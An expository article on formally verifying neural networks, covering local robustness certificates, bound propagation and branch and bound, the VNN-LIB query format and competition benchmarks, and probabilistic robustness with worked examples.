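# Verifying neural networks beyond local robustness: probabilistic, geometric, global and fairness properties

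## Local robustness and how a verifier proves it

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to show that a trained network behaves as specified on every input in a given set, whereas testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried. The field borrows from program verification, where a proof can show that code computes exactly the function its author intended. This is rarely possible for neural networks because the intended function is hard to specify. For example, nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat in a photograph, as Albarghouthi (2021) points out in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*. Researchers therefore prove narrower properties that a good network should have.

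Researchers who verify neural networks have studied local robustness more than any other property. It means that the predicted class stays the same everywhere within a small distance of one given input. Other work covers robustness to most perturbations, robustness to rotations and similar transformations, robustness at all inputs at once, and fairness between people. Many of the methods for these properties adapt techniques first developed for local robustness.

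### Classifiers, balls and margins

A classifier takes a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, passes it through layers of neurons, and computes one score for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score. Each layer applies an affine map, in which every neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and adds a constant, and then an activation function. Most verification work concerns the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU is active when its input is positive and inactive when its input is negative. It is linear in either state, and verifiers rely heavily on this property.

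An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that the network misclassifies it. Minor vandalism on a stop sign, for instance, can make a vehicle's vision system miss the sign. Attack algorithms search for such inputs, but a failed search doesn't prove that none exist. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, compared a strong attack with an exact search on a classifier of handwritten digits. At the largest perturbation size they tried, the attack showed the classifier failing on 39% of the test images, but the true figure was 49%.

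Researchers define "slightly" using a ball, the set of inputs within distance $\varepsilon$ of a given input $x_0$. They usually measure distance by the largest change to any single coordinate, written $\|x-x_0\|_\infty$, which makes the ball a box. For an image with $\varepsilon = 2/255$, each colour value may move up or down by up to two steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, independently of the others.

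Local robustness at $x_0$ is then the following condition, in the form that Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) give in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, with $N(x)$ for the class that the network predicts at $x$:

$$\forall x:\quad \|x-x_0\|_\infty\le\varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; N(x)=N(x_0)$$

A network is locally robust at $x_0$ if it gives the same class to $x_0$ and to every input $x$ whose coordinates each differ from the corresponding coordinate of $x_0$ by at most epsilon.

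Verifiers work with an equivalent statement about scores. The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class. If $c$ is the class predicted at $x_0$ and $f_j(x)$ is the score of class $j$, the margin is

$$m(x)=f_c(x)-\max_{j\ne c} f_j(x).$$

For a fixed $c$, the margin is negative at any $x$ in the ball where another class scores higher than $c$, so the network is locally robust when the smallest margin in the ball is positive. Many classifiers also turn their scores into probabilities with the softmax function, $e^{f_i}/\sum_j e^{f_j}$, which preserves the order of the classes and therefore the prediction.

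The definition does not require the prediction to be correct, so a network that labels a cat as a dog throughout the ball is locally robust there. Tjeng and colleagues use the true label instead of the predicted one, so a misclassified input counts as a failure. The definition also does not specify $\varepsilon$, and a sensible value for an input deep inside a class may be far too large for one near the boundary between two classes. Given a verifier, one can at least use binary search to find the largest $\varepsilon$ for which the network is robust at a given input.

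A proof that the network has the property on the ball is a certificate. It covers that ball only.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, use a running example with two inputs, two ReLUs and one output:

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad x_1,x_2\in[0,1].$$

The input square is the ball of radius 0.5 around the point (0.5, 0.5). We can pose a robustness question by treating $y$ as the score of class A and adding a class B whose score is always 2.25. At the centre $y$ is 1, so the network predicts B with a margin of 1.25. The network is locally robust at the centre if $y$ stays below 2.25 on the whole square.

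The first ReLU never has a negative input. If $x_1\ge x_2$, the second ReLU is active too and $y=2x_1$; otherwise the second ReLU outputs 0 and $y=x_1+x_2$. Neither expression exceeds 2, so the true range of $y$ is [0, 2] and class B always wins by at least 0.25. A network with thousands of ReLUs has too many such cases to list, so verifiers start with a method that takes less computation.

Bound propagation computes, layer by layer, a set that contains every value the neurons can take. The simplest sets are intervals. Here $x_1+x_2$ lies in [0, 2] and $x_1-x_2$ lies in [−1, 1]. After the ReLUs the intervals are [0, 2] and [0, 1], and adding them gives [0, 3] for the output. This interval is correct but loose, since no input produces an output of 3. The resulting lower bound on the margin is 2.25 − 3 = −0.75, which is negative, so interval propagation does not certify the network.

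Part of the looseness comes from treating the two neurons as independent. The first can reach 2 only when $x_2=1$, and the second can reach 1 only when $x_2=0$. The usual remedy is to carry each neuron along as a linear expression in the inputs. That is exact as long as every ReLU has a decided state, because an active ReLU copies its expression and an inactive one gives zero. The first ReLU is decided in this sense. The second is undecided, since its input can have either sign, and something linear has to stand in for its bent graph. On [−1, 1] the graph lies above zero and below the straight line $(z+1)/2$, which gives

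$$y\le x_1+x_2+\tfrac12(x_1-x_2+1)=1.5x_1+0.5x_2+0.5\le 2.5.$$

The range shrinks to [0, 2.5] and the worst margin is −0.25, so the result is still inconclusive. All of the remaining error comes from the undecided ReLU. The bound reaches 2.5 at $x_1=x_2=1$, where the ReLU actually outputs 0 but the line allows 0.5.

The verifier now splits on the sign of $x_1-x_2$. Where it is positive or zero, the output is $2x_1$, which is at most 2. Where it is negative, the output is $x_1+x_2$, which is also at most 2. Both halves have a margin of at least 0.25, which completes the proof. Without the linear expressions, the split would have gained nothing, because plain intervals would still give [0, 2] + [0, 1] = [0, 3] on the first half.

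Verifiers can propagate other representations besides intervals and linear expressions. Athavale and colleagues use zonotopes, which are sets defined by a centre and a list of directions along which points may move by a limited amount. Each undecided ReLU adds a direction to account for the approximation error. Their zonotope bounds this output by [0, 3]. They also run the same network on two inputs at once to bound how far the outputs can differ.

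### Branch and bound

Splitting a verification problem into smaller cases until the bounds settle each one is called branch and bound. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, showed that several earlier verifiers were special cases of it. For local robustness the procedure runs as follows:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole ball. If it is positive, the property holds.
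2. If not, look for an input in the ball with a negative margin. Any such input is a counterexample and ends the search.
3. If none turns up, split the problem in two. Either fix one undecided ReLU as active in one part and inactive in the other, or cut the input box in half.
4. Bound each part again, discard every part whose lower bound is positive, and keep splitting the rest.

The choice of split makes a large difference. On the small network, splitting the input square works even with plain intervals, but squares of side $s$ along the edge $x_1=1$ give an upper bound of $2+s$, so repeated halving must shrink them to a side of 1/8 to get below 2.25. Splitting on the ReLU needed only two cases. Bunel and colleagues found that splitting the input works well when there are few inputs. For convolutional networks, the standard type for images, they found that splitting ReLUs worked better,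 choosing each one by a quick estimate of how much the split would improve the bound.

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it settles every case given enough time. Interval arithmetic is sound because the range it computes always contains the true range, but the example shows that it is incomplete. Adding branching makes it complete, as *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) explains, since each split tightens the bounds. ReLU splitting must end because once every ReLU has a fixed state, the whole network is linear. The remaining problem is a linear program (optimising a linear function under linear constraints), which standard solvers handle exactly and fast. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) used this argument in *Reluplex* to prove their verifier complete.

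Soundness proofs usually assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), who organise the field's annual competition, warn in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that when an output lies extremely close to the boundary of a property, numerical details of how the network runs can determine whether an input counts as a counterexample. A few tools guard against rounding errors. One is PyRAT, whose developers describe it as sound under floating-point arithmetic when it runs on a CPU but do not claim this for its GPU mode.

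### The exact encoding

One can also hand the entire problem to a general-purpose solver as a mixed-integer program, which is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Affine layers are already linear constraints. For an undecided ReLU with input $z$ between $l<0$ and $u>0$ and output $r$, Tjeng and colleagues add a variable $a$ that must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

$$r\ge 0,\qquad r\ge z,\qquad r\le u\,a,\qquad r\le z-l(1-a).$$

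If $a=0$, the first and third constraints force $r=0$, and the second then requires $z\le 0$, so the ReLU is inactive. If $a=1$, the second and fourth force $r=z$, so the ReLU is active. The constraints therefore describe the ReLU exactly. In the small network, $l=-1$ and $u=1$, and the maximum of $x_1+x_2+r$ is 2. If $a$ can take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints loosen to the straight-line bound used above, and the maximum is 2.5 again.

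Bound propagation supplies the numbers $l$ and $u$. A ReLU that these bounds decide needs no integer variable. Tjeng and colleagues run interval arithmetic first and use slower, tighter methods only for ReLUs that are still undecided.

### Why undecided ReLUs drive the cost

Deciding whether some input in a given set violates a property is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but finding one is as hard as a large family of problems that no known algorithm solves quickly in every case. Katz and colleagues argued this in 2017 by turning logical formulas into networks. Inputs of 0 and 1 represent false and true. For a clause "$q_1$ or $q_2$ or $q_3$", the expression $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-q_1-q_2-q_3)$ equals 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 if none is. The sum over all clauses equals the number of clauses exactly when the formula is true. An algorithm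 that can decide whether the network ever reaches this total can therefore decide whether any assignment makes the formula true.

The original proof did not show that a counterexample can always be written down in reasonable space, and its method for keeping the inputs at 0 or 1 did not work. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired both flaws and showed that the problem is just as hard with only one hidden layer and a single output. Certifying a network is the complementary problem of proving that a claim holds for every input, and it is coNP-complete, as *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) notes.

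Sälzer and Lange's proof also shows that the hard part is guessing which state each ReLU is in. Once the states are given, the problem can be solved with a linear program. With $n$ undecided ReLUs there are up to $2^n$ combinations of states, and if $n$ stays below a fixed limit the problem takes only polynomial time. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that the number of inputs matters too, because under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no algorithm does essentially better than enumeration whose running time grows exponentially with that number.

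These are worst cases. In practice a small ball decides most ReLUs in advance, and how many it decides depends strongly on training. Tjeng and colleagues measured this on classifiers of handwritten digits, with $\varepsilon=0.1$ on pixel values from 0 to 1:

| Network and training | ReLUs | Undecided (mean) | Mean time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, trained to improve provable bounds | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
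| Small convolutional, trained on adversarial examples | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
| Large convolutional, trained to improve provable bounds | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |

The first two networks have the same architecture, but the second took almost forty times as long to verify. The third has ten times as many ReLUs as the second and took a third of the time. The total number of ReLUs is therefore a poor guide to verification time. Undecided ReLUs explain part of the difference, but the solver could also rule out more rival classes in advance for the first and third networks. The times are from old hardware and an old solver.

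Verifiers have since moved most of the work to GPUs, where they bound many parts of a split problem at once. The leading tools in the 2026 competition were α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT, and Ladner and colleagues report that GPU bound propagation combined with branch and bound again performed best. Even a complete verifier, however, needs enough time to settle every question. One benchmark in that competition draws on 60,000 local robustness questions about six image classifiers. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per question, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of them unsettled, and for one of the six networks it ran out of time on 14% of the questions.

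## Why verification has concentrated on single inputs

Local robustness can be specified without knowledge of the application, and proving it takes less computation than proving a property of the whole input space. For several years, the standard file format for verification problems also made it awkward to express properties that compare two runs of a network.

### A property that suits any classifier

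The intended function of a network is usually too hard to write down, so verification starts from narrower requirements. Katz and colleagues note that engineers can write such requirements for one system at a time, as they did for ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft made up of 45 small networks. Each network takes five numbers describing the situation in the air and recommends a turn. Because the inputs are physical quantities, an engineer can state which advice would be wrong in a given situation. Nobody can write such rules for a small photograph, whose inputs are 3,072 colour values.

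Katz and colleagues proposed instead to prove properties that are desirable in every network. Local robustness is one such property, since a small change in the input should not normally cause a large change in the output. Stating it requires only a trained classifier, some example inputs and a value of $\varepsilon$, so a short script can turn any test set into thousands of verification questions without help from a subject expert. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) calls this approach "data as specification", because labelled examples replace a description of correct behaviour.

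### The cost of a larger domain and a second copy

Within a small ball around an input, most ReLUs are either always active or always inactive, so a verifier has fewer cases to split. Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' verifier, relies on this. It solves the linear part of the problem first and derives bounds on the neurons as it goes.

In the two-input network from the previous section, the second ReLU is undecided over the whole unit square because $x_1-x_2$ can have either sign. In the ball of radius 0.1 around (0.8, 0.2), $x_1-x_2$ lies between 0.4 and 0.8, so the ReLU is active and plain interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2.0 on the output. Class B's score of 2.25 is higher, which proves robustness without any splitting.

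Global robustness lacks most of this advantage. In the version that Katz and colleagues used, any two inputs in a domain that lie close together must receive nearly equal scores. The domain is usually large, so its bounds leave more ReLUs undecided. Neither input is fixed, so the verifier also has to analyze two copies of the network together. If 20 ReLUs are undecided in each copy, the maximum number of combinations of states rises from $2^{20}$, about a million, to $2^{40}$, about a trillion. In 2017 Reluplex could prove local robustness for networks with several hundred neurons, but global robustness only for networks with a few dozen.

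Katz and colleagues recommended an interim compromise, which keeps one input $x_0$ fixed but requires the score of every class to change by less than a set amount within the ball. Checking this needs only one copy of the network, because the scores at $x_0$ are already known. The condition also suits inputs near a class boundary, where the label may reasonably change but the scores should not jump. They tested one ACAS Xu network at five arbitrary inputs. All five passed with the loosest limit on the scores, and each check took between 400 seconds and more than ten hours on a single machine. With the strictest limit, two of the five failed.

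Verifiers now handle much larger networks, but the properties checked on the largest ones still concern single inputs. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties posed for VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Each property concerned changes to one photograph, and some allowed only a single pixel to change. Another benchmark, cersyve, requires proofs that hold at every state of a controlled system. Its networks have between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs, according to Ladner and colleagues. The benchmark designers chose these sizes, so they show what people thought worth attempting rather than the limit of what is possible.

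### What the query format allowed

Since 2021 the competition has used a machine-readable language called VNN-LIB for verification queries, with the network stored in a separate file. A VNN-LIB query describes a counterexample to the property. The verifier searches for values that satisfy every assertion in the query, and if none exist, the property holds.

VNN-LIB 1.0 was designed for one network with one input and one output, where the input could be a long list of numbers such as an image. The variables X0, X1 and so on stood for the input's entries, and Y0, Y1 and so on for the output's. This suits local robustness, where the verifier searches for a single bad $x$. The format had no direct way to express a question about two runs, so researchers merged two copies of the network into one larger file. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that the verifier then cannot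 share bounds between the copies, and that the file it checks is no longer the file that people run.

The format also made some single-run properties awkward to express. One competition benchmark requires the output of an aircraft-taxiing controller to stay close to a linear function of its input. Version 1.0 of the format could not relate inputs to outputs, so the designers had to add a connection that copies the input to the output. The designers of another benchmark, on electrical grids, built the sines and cosines of the power equations into the network.

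*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced a replacement for the earlier version in December 2025. A query can now declare several networks, each with several inputs and outputs, and can refer to values in hidden layers. It must also state the type of number used. The type `real` lets the verifier treat the network as a function on exact real numbers, although the deployed network will round.

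The following query uses two runs of the small network to check whether its output can ever fall when $x_1$ rises and $x_2$ stays the same. It omits the line that gives the version number.

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input A real [2])
  (declare-output B real [1]))

(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input C real [2])
  (declare-output D real [1]))

(assert (and (>= A[0] 0.0) (<= A[0] 1.0)
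             (>= A[1] 0.0) (<= A[1] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= C[0] A[0]) (<= C[0] 1.0)
             (== C[1] A[1])))
(assert (< D[0] B[0]))
```

The two declarations introduce a run with input A and output B and a run with input C and output D. The first assertion places A in the unit square. The second gives C the same second coordinate as A and a first coordinate at least as large. The third requires D to be less than B. No pair of inputs satisfies all three, because the output of this network rises by one or two units for every unit of $x_1$. The network is therefore monotone in $x_1$, meaning that raising $x_1$ never lowers the output. Monotonicity is a hyperproperty, a property that compares several runs of the same network. It compares two runs, so it belongs to the class called 2-safety.

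The line `(equal-to f)` declares that both runs use the same model file, so the verifier can reuse bounds from one run in the other. Roy and colleagues expect this to make verification much more efficient. A similar declaration, `isomorphic-to`, covers two networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining.

Some properties still cannot be expressed directly in version 2.0. Probabilistic robustness and group fairness depend on how probable certain inputs are, but a query can only express whether such inputs exist. The arithmetic is limited to addition, subtraction and multiplication, so anyone verifying a rotation still has to represent the sines and cosines elsewhere.

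### What the competition benchmarks test

The annual competition gives a rough picture of what the field works on. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list 25 benchmarks and describe 22 of them. Sorted by the property they test, they divide as follows:

| Property | Benchmarks | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Local robustness around one input | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, VGGNet16, ViT, traffic signs, CORA, YOLO, safeNLP, MetaRoom, distribution shift | 10 |
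| Local robustness mixed with other properties | Collins RUL, Relusplitter | 2 |
| Rules or error bounds for one application | ACAS Xu, NN4Sys, LinearizeNN, ml4acopf, cGAN | 5 |
| Certificates for control systems | cersyve, LSNC-ReLU | 2 |
| Artificial problems, mostly to test verifiers | TLL Verify Bench, SAT ReLU, SoundnessBench | 3 |
| No description | Collins Aerospace, CCTSDB, MalBeWare | 3 |

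Local robustness is the largest group but makes up less than half of the benchmarks. Three of the ten use something other than a plain ball of pixel changes. In safeNLP, the input set is a box around the numerical representations of one sentence and its paraphrases. The distribution-shift benchmark puts a second network in front of the classifier to generate slanted versions of a handwritten digit. MetaRoom covers the pixel values a camera could record if it moved or turned very slightly, for example by a hundredth of a millimetre.

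The other properties come from particular applications. NN4Sys includes networks that estimate how many database records match a query, and some of its properties require a larger input to give a larger estimate. Collins RUL uses networks that predict the remaining life of an aircraft component. Its properties include robustness and monotonicity near a given input, and rules that the prediction must fall in a certain range under certain conditions. In LSNC-ReLU, the task is to prove that a neural controller keeps a simulated drone stable. None of the described benchmarks covers fairness between people or the probability of failure.

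Local robustness looks more dominant by number of questions than by number of benchmarks. In the 2026 competition, 11 of the 30 benchmarks test local robustness, and they contain 2,227 of the 3,618 questions, or 62%. One of them, safeNLP, supplies 1,080 of those questions, and without it the share is 45%.

The 2026 results do not suggest that local questions are always easier. α,β-CROWN settled all 186 questions about ACAS Xu and all 194 in NN4Sys, but only 160 of the 200 local questions about the CIFAR-100 image classifiers. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 neurons and five inputs, while the CIFAR-100 classifiers have millions of parameters and 3,072 inputs. The designers of the CIFAR-100 benchmark also removed the images that a basic method could already certify.

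Every benchmark in the main track of 2026 came in both versions of VNN-LIB. Four benchmarks in the secondary track, with 50 questions each, came only in version 2.0. Judging by their names, one compares ACAS Xu networks that share a structure and another tests whether ACAS Xu networks are monotone. Only six of the thirteen tools scored in the secondary track. α,β-CROWN had the top score on each of the track's six benchmarks, but scores are relative to the best tool, so they don't show how many questions it settled.

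### What local certificates leave unproved

New inputs rarely fall inside a ball that has already been checked. Geng and colleagues measured distances between images of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. For every digit, even the two most similar images were more than 0.05 apart, and 0.05 was the largest radius in the 2021 competition. Certifying a ball around every training image would therefore have covered none of the test images. Larger balls don't solve the problem, because they start to include adversarial examples. One image of a 1 had an adversarial example at distance 0.2 that the network classified as an 8, while a test image of a 1 was further from the original image.

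One proposal is to describe a class by the behaviour of the network's neurons. For each digit, researchers recorded which neurons were active, and which were inactive, for at least 99% of the training images. They then used a verifier to check whether any input with this pattern could receive another label. For the digit 1, the verifier proved that none could, and the proof covered the whole input space rather than a ball around one image. The pattern fitted 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1, or 84%.

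When the threshold kept only the neurons that behaved identically for all training images, the pattern fitted 99% of the test images of a 1, but it was so loose that the verifier found misclassified inputs that followed it, even within 0.2 of a given image. Also, because the method uses the network itself to define the region, a person might not see a 1 in every input there, even when a proof shows that the network classifies them all as a 1.

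Many harmless changes to an image also fall outside the ball. If a photograph contains a sharp edge between black and white, shifting it by one pixel turns some black pixels white. Those pixels change by the full range, so the shifted image is as far from the original as any image can be under the usual distance. A person would hardly notice the shift, but a certificate for changes of 2/255 per colour value does not cover it.

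Conversely, a ball can contain changes that a person would notice and that alter the correct answer. If every pixel value may change by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the ball around any image contains the same uniform grey image. A network then cannot label a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog correctly and be robust at both, because it would have to give the grey image both labels. The problem also arises at smaller radii. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered images within the radius for which a network was provably robust, and human labellers assigned some of the results to a different class. On those images, the network kept its original prediction, as the certificate guaranteed, and was therefore wrong.

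Finally, a certificate applies to one set of weights. Training the same architecture from a different random seed produces a different network, which has to be verified separately. The share of certified inputs can also depend on the verifier. In the 2026 competition report, one CIFAR-10 classifier had an accuracy of 83.5% and was certified on 66.0% of the test images. A wider version was more accurate, at 85.4%, but was certified on only 60.3%. However, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 14% of the images for the wider network, compared with 6.6% for the other, so the wider network may be just as robust.

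### The case for local certificates

Local robustness is nevertheless a precise property. Two research groups that use the same network, inputs and radius are answering the same mathematical question, and a counterexample from either settles it. Researchers can therefore compare verifiers and measure progress from year to year.

The checks are also easy to run in parallel, since each input is a separate problem. Katz and colleagues split the work for each input as well, using five machines, which made the longer checks about four times as fast. A global check can be split too, by dividing the domain, but each part still needs two copies of the network.

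The strongest reply to the problem of unseen inputs is statistical. Katz and colleagues suggest drawing test inputs at random from a distribution that represents expected use. The share that can be certified then estimates how often the network is provably robust on new inputs. For the CIFAR-10 classifier with certificates on 66.0% of 10,000 test images, the usual formula for sampling error gives a 95% confidence interval of about 65% to 67%. This assumes that the test images resemble those the network will meet. The estimate is also only an average, so it does not show whether the network will be robust on any particular new image.

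One can find that out by running the verifier on the new image. The check does not require the true label, but it can take many minutes, which makes it of little use to a system that must respond at once.

### Which part of the formula changes

The alternatives to local robustness can be understood as changes to its formula, which requires $N(x)=N(x_0)$ for all $x$ with $\|x-x_0\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$. Some change the required equality as well as the inputs it covers. Global robustness, for example, cannot require the same class for every pair of nearby inputs, because any classifier that uses more than one class has boundaries between classes. Group fairness differs most from the formula because it compares rates across groups instead of outputs for particular inputs.

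| Property | Part of the local formula | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic robustness | "for all $x$" | for at least a stated share of randomly drawn $x$ |
| Geometric robustness | the ball around $x_0$ | all images obtained from $x_0$ by a stated range of rotations, shifts or similar transformations |
| Global robustness | the single input $x_0$ | every input in a domain |
| Individual fairness | nearness of $x$ to $x_0$ | likeness between two people in the respects that should matter |

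## Probabilistic robustness: tolerating rare failures

Local robustness fails if a single perturbation in the ball changes the predicted class, however unlikely that perturbation is. Probabilistic robustness allows failures if they are rare under a stated noise distribution.

### The definition at one input

Let $D$ be a probability distribution over perturbations $\delta$. A network is probabilistically robust at $x_0$ with tolerance $\kappa$ if

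$$\Pr_{\delta\sim D}\big[N(x_0+\delta)=N(x_0)\big]\;\ge\;1-\kappa.$$

The distribution is part of the property, so changing it can make a true statement false. A common choice is to draw each coordinate of $\delta$ independently and uniformly from $[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]$, which spreads the noise evenly over the ball. Many papers replace $N(x_0)$ with the true label.

The two-input network from the first section is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose class B always scores 1.9 instead of 2.25. The network still predicts B at the centre of the unit square, but it is no longer locally robust there, because the score $y$ of class A reaches 2 at the point (1, 0). Where $x_1\ge x_2$, $y$ equals $2x_1$ and exceeds 1.9 in a strip of area 0.04875. Where $x_1<x_2$, $y$ equals $x_1+x_2$ and exceeds 1.9 in a small triangle of area 0.0025. The failure probability under uniform noise is therefore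 5.125%, so the network is probabilistically robust with $\kappa=0.06$ but not with $\kappa=0.05$.

With uniform noise and $\kappa=0$, the definition matches local robustness, except possibly where scores tie. The scores of a ReLU network vary continuously, so if another class scores strictly higher at one point of the ball, it also does so in a small region around that point, and uniform noise lands in that region with positive probability.

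### Averages and pairs of inputs

Researchers summarise probabilistic robustness over a test set by either the average probability of keeping the right class or the share of images whose failure probability is at most a tolerance $\kappa$. An average of 99% can come from a network that misclassifies 1% of the noisy versions of every image, or from one that misclassifies all noisy versions of 1% of the images and none of the rest. With $\kappa=0.01$, 100% of the images pass for the first network and 99% for the second.

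Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, put the distribution of real inputs into the property itself. With $P$ for that distribution and $f$ for the network's numerical outputs, they require

$$\Pr_{x,x'\sim P}\Big(\|f(x')-f(x)\|\le k\,\|x'-x\|\;\Big|\;\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon\Big)\ge 1-\kappa.$$

If two randomly drawn inputs lie within $\varepsilon$ of each other, then with probability at least $1-\kappa$, the network's outputs $f$ must differ by at most $k$ times the distance between the inputs. For a classifier, $f$ can be the softmax probabilities. The condition limits how fast these probabilities change, but the predicted class may still differ between two inputs near a decision boundary.

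This definition doesn't require picking an $x_0$ by hand, but it is uninformative when close pairs hardly ever occur. Among the handwritten digits that Geng and colleagues measured, for instance, no two training images of the same digit would count as close at $\varepsilon=0.05$. Mangal and colleagues outlined an algorithm for checking the property but did not test it. The algorithm joins two copies of the network, computes a region that contains every violating pair, and samples within that region to estimate the probability of a violation.

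### Certain proofs and statistical guarantees

A robustness claim can involve two probabilities that are easy to confuse. The tolerance $\kappa$ is the highest probability of failure that the claim allows under random noise. If the verification method relies on random samples, there is also a probability that an unlucky sample led to a false conclusion.

The 5.125% above is a probability, and the calculation establishes it with certainty. *PROVEN* (2018) gives a formula for certificates of this kind on larger networks when the noise is Gaussian with mean zero, or independent and bounded. Requiring robustness to 99.99% of the noise instead of all of it increased the certified distance by up to 78.9% on small networks and 32.8% on large ones. The paper calls the 99.99% a "confidence level", although it measures how much of the noise the network must tolerate, not how certain the proof is.

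A statistical guarantee can also concern the worst case. Randomised smoothing, which classifies an input by a vote over noisy copies of it, can guarantee with 99.9% confidence that no perturbation within some radius changes the result. Such guarantees also exist for networks that predict numbers. *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (Levene and Harris, 2026) treats the network as a black box and derives an upper bound on its mean squared error that holds with high probability.

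| Which perturbations the claim covers | Certain proof | Statistical guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Every perturbation in the ball | Local robustness certificate | Randomised smoothing |
| All but a share $\kappa$ of the noise | *PROVEN* | Estimate from random samples |

### An example with 3,072 pixel values

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. A classifier could add them up and choose between two classes based on whether the total exceeds a threshold. If every value may change by up to $\varepsilon$, an attacker can lower the total by $3{,}072\,\varepsilon$.

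Random noise behaves very differently. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sum of independent, bounded random numbers is likely to stray from its average. For $n$ perturbations drawn independently and uniformly from $[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]$, it gives

$$\Pr\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i\le -t\Big]\;\le\;\exp\!\Big(-\frac{t^2}{2n\varepsilon^2}\Big).$$

With $n=3{,}072$ and $t=320\,\varepsilon$, the exponent is −16.7 and the bound is about 6 in 100 million. The true probability is far smaller, because $320\,\varepsilon$ is ten standard deviations.

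Suppose that the total for some image exceeds the threshold by $320\,\varepsilon$. The classifier is almost certain to withstand the noise, and a test with a million random samples would have at most a 6% chance of finding even one failure. Yet an attacker can change the classification by lowering each value by slightly more than $0.104\,\varepsilon$, about a tenth of the permitted change. Independent errors mostly cancel, so their sum typically grows with the square root of the number of pixels, whereas an attacker can push every pixel in the same direction.

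Real networks are not linear, but they show the same gap. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset with $\varepsilon=8/255$. The network kept the right class for 99.30% of uniform perturbations, but for only 6.33% of the images under attack.

### Why tolerate failures at all

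Most disturbances occur without an attacker. Sensors produce random noise, and vibration or temperature changes can affect a camera. Mangal and colleagues argue that in such settings a failure on a very unlikely input may be acceptable, and that practical networks cannot be robust to every nearby input.

Worst-case robustness also tends to reduce accuracy. The usual way to make a network robust in this sense is adversarial training, which attacks it at every training step and teaches it to classify the altered images correctly. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, showed in a simple model that tolerating rare failures can remove almost all of this loss of accuracy. Their two classes are Gaussian clouds in $d$ dimensions, and an input counts as an error if the classifier gets more than a share $\kappa$ of the perturbations around it wrong. For any fixed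 $\kappa$ above zero, the gap between the best linear classifier's error rate and the lowest possible ordinary error rate shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$, but for $\kappa=0$ it does not shrink. Tolerating rare failures helps because, as in the pixel example, nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional Euclidean ball lies close to any given plane through its centre, so a random perturbation hardly moves an input towards the class boundary.

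They also devised a training method, which draws random perturbations of each image and minimises the average loss over the worst of them. On CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon=8/255$, they obtained the following percentages of test images:

| Training | Correct without noise | Correct for at least 99% of uniform noise | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38 | 79.17 | 1.25 |
| Adversarial | 84.38 | 82.32 | 47.07 |
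| Probabilistic | 93.82 | 88.55 | 0.71 |

The method reduced accuracy by about half a percentage point, compared with ten points for adversarial training. It performed better under noise but gave no protection against attacks.

### Attackers, unknown noise and repeated use

That last column supports the most obvious objection to probabilistic robustness, that attackers do not pick perturbations at random. Advocates of the property largely accept this. Mangal and colleagues restrict their definition to non-adversarial settings, and Wang and colleagues present probabilistic robustness as a complement to worst-case robustness. It can still cover an attacker who only tries random noise, but it is the wrong property to certify when someone can search for failures and would gain from finding one.

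A less obvious difficulty is that someone has to choose the noise distribution. Suppose the noise in the pixel example is a change in brightness, which adds the same uniformly drawn number to all 3,072 values. Each individual value has the same distribution as before, but the changes no longer cancel each other out, and the probability that the total falls by more than $320\,\varepsilon$ rises from less than 6 in 100 million to 45%. A certificate for independent noise would be badly misleading for a camera whose exposure drifts.

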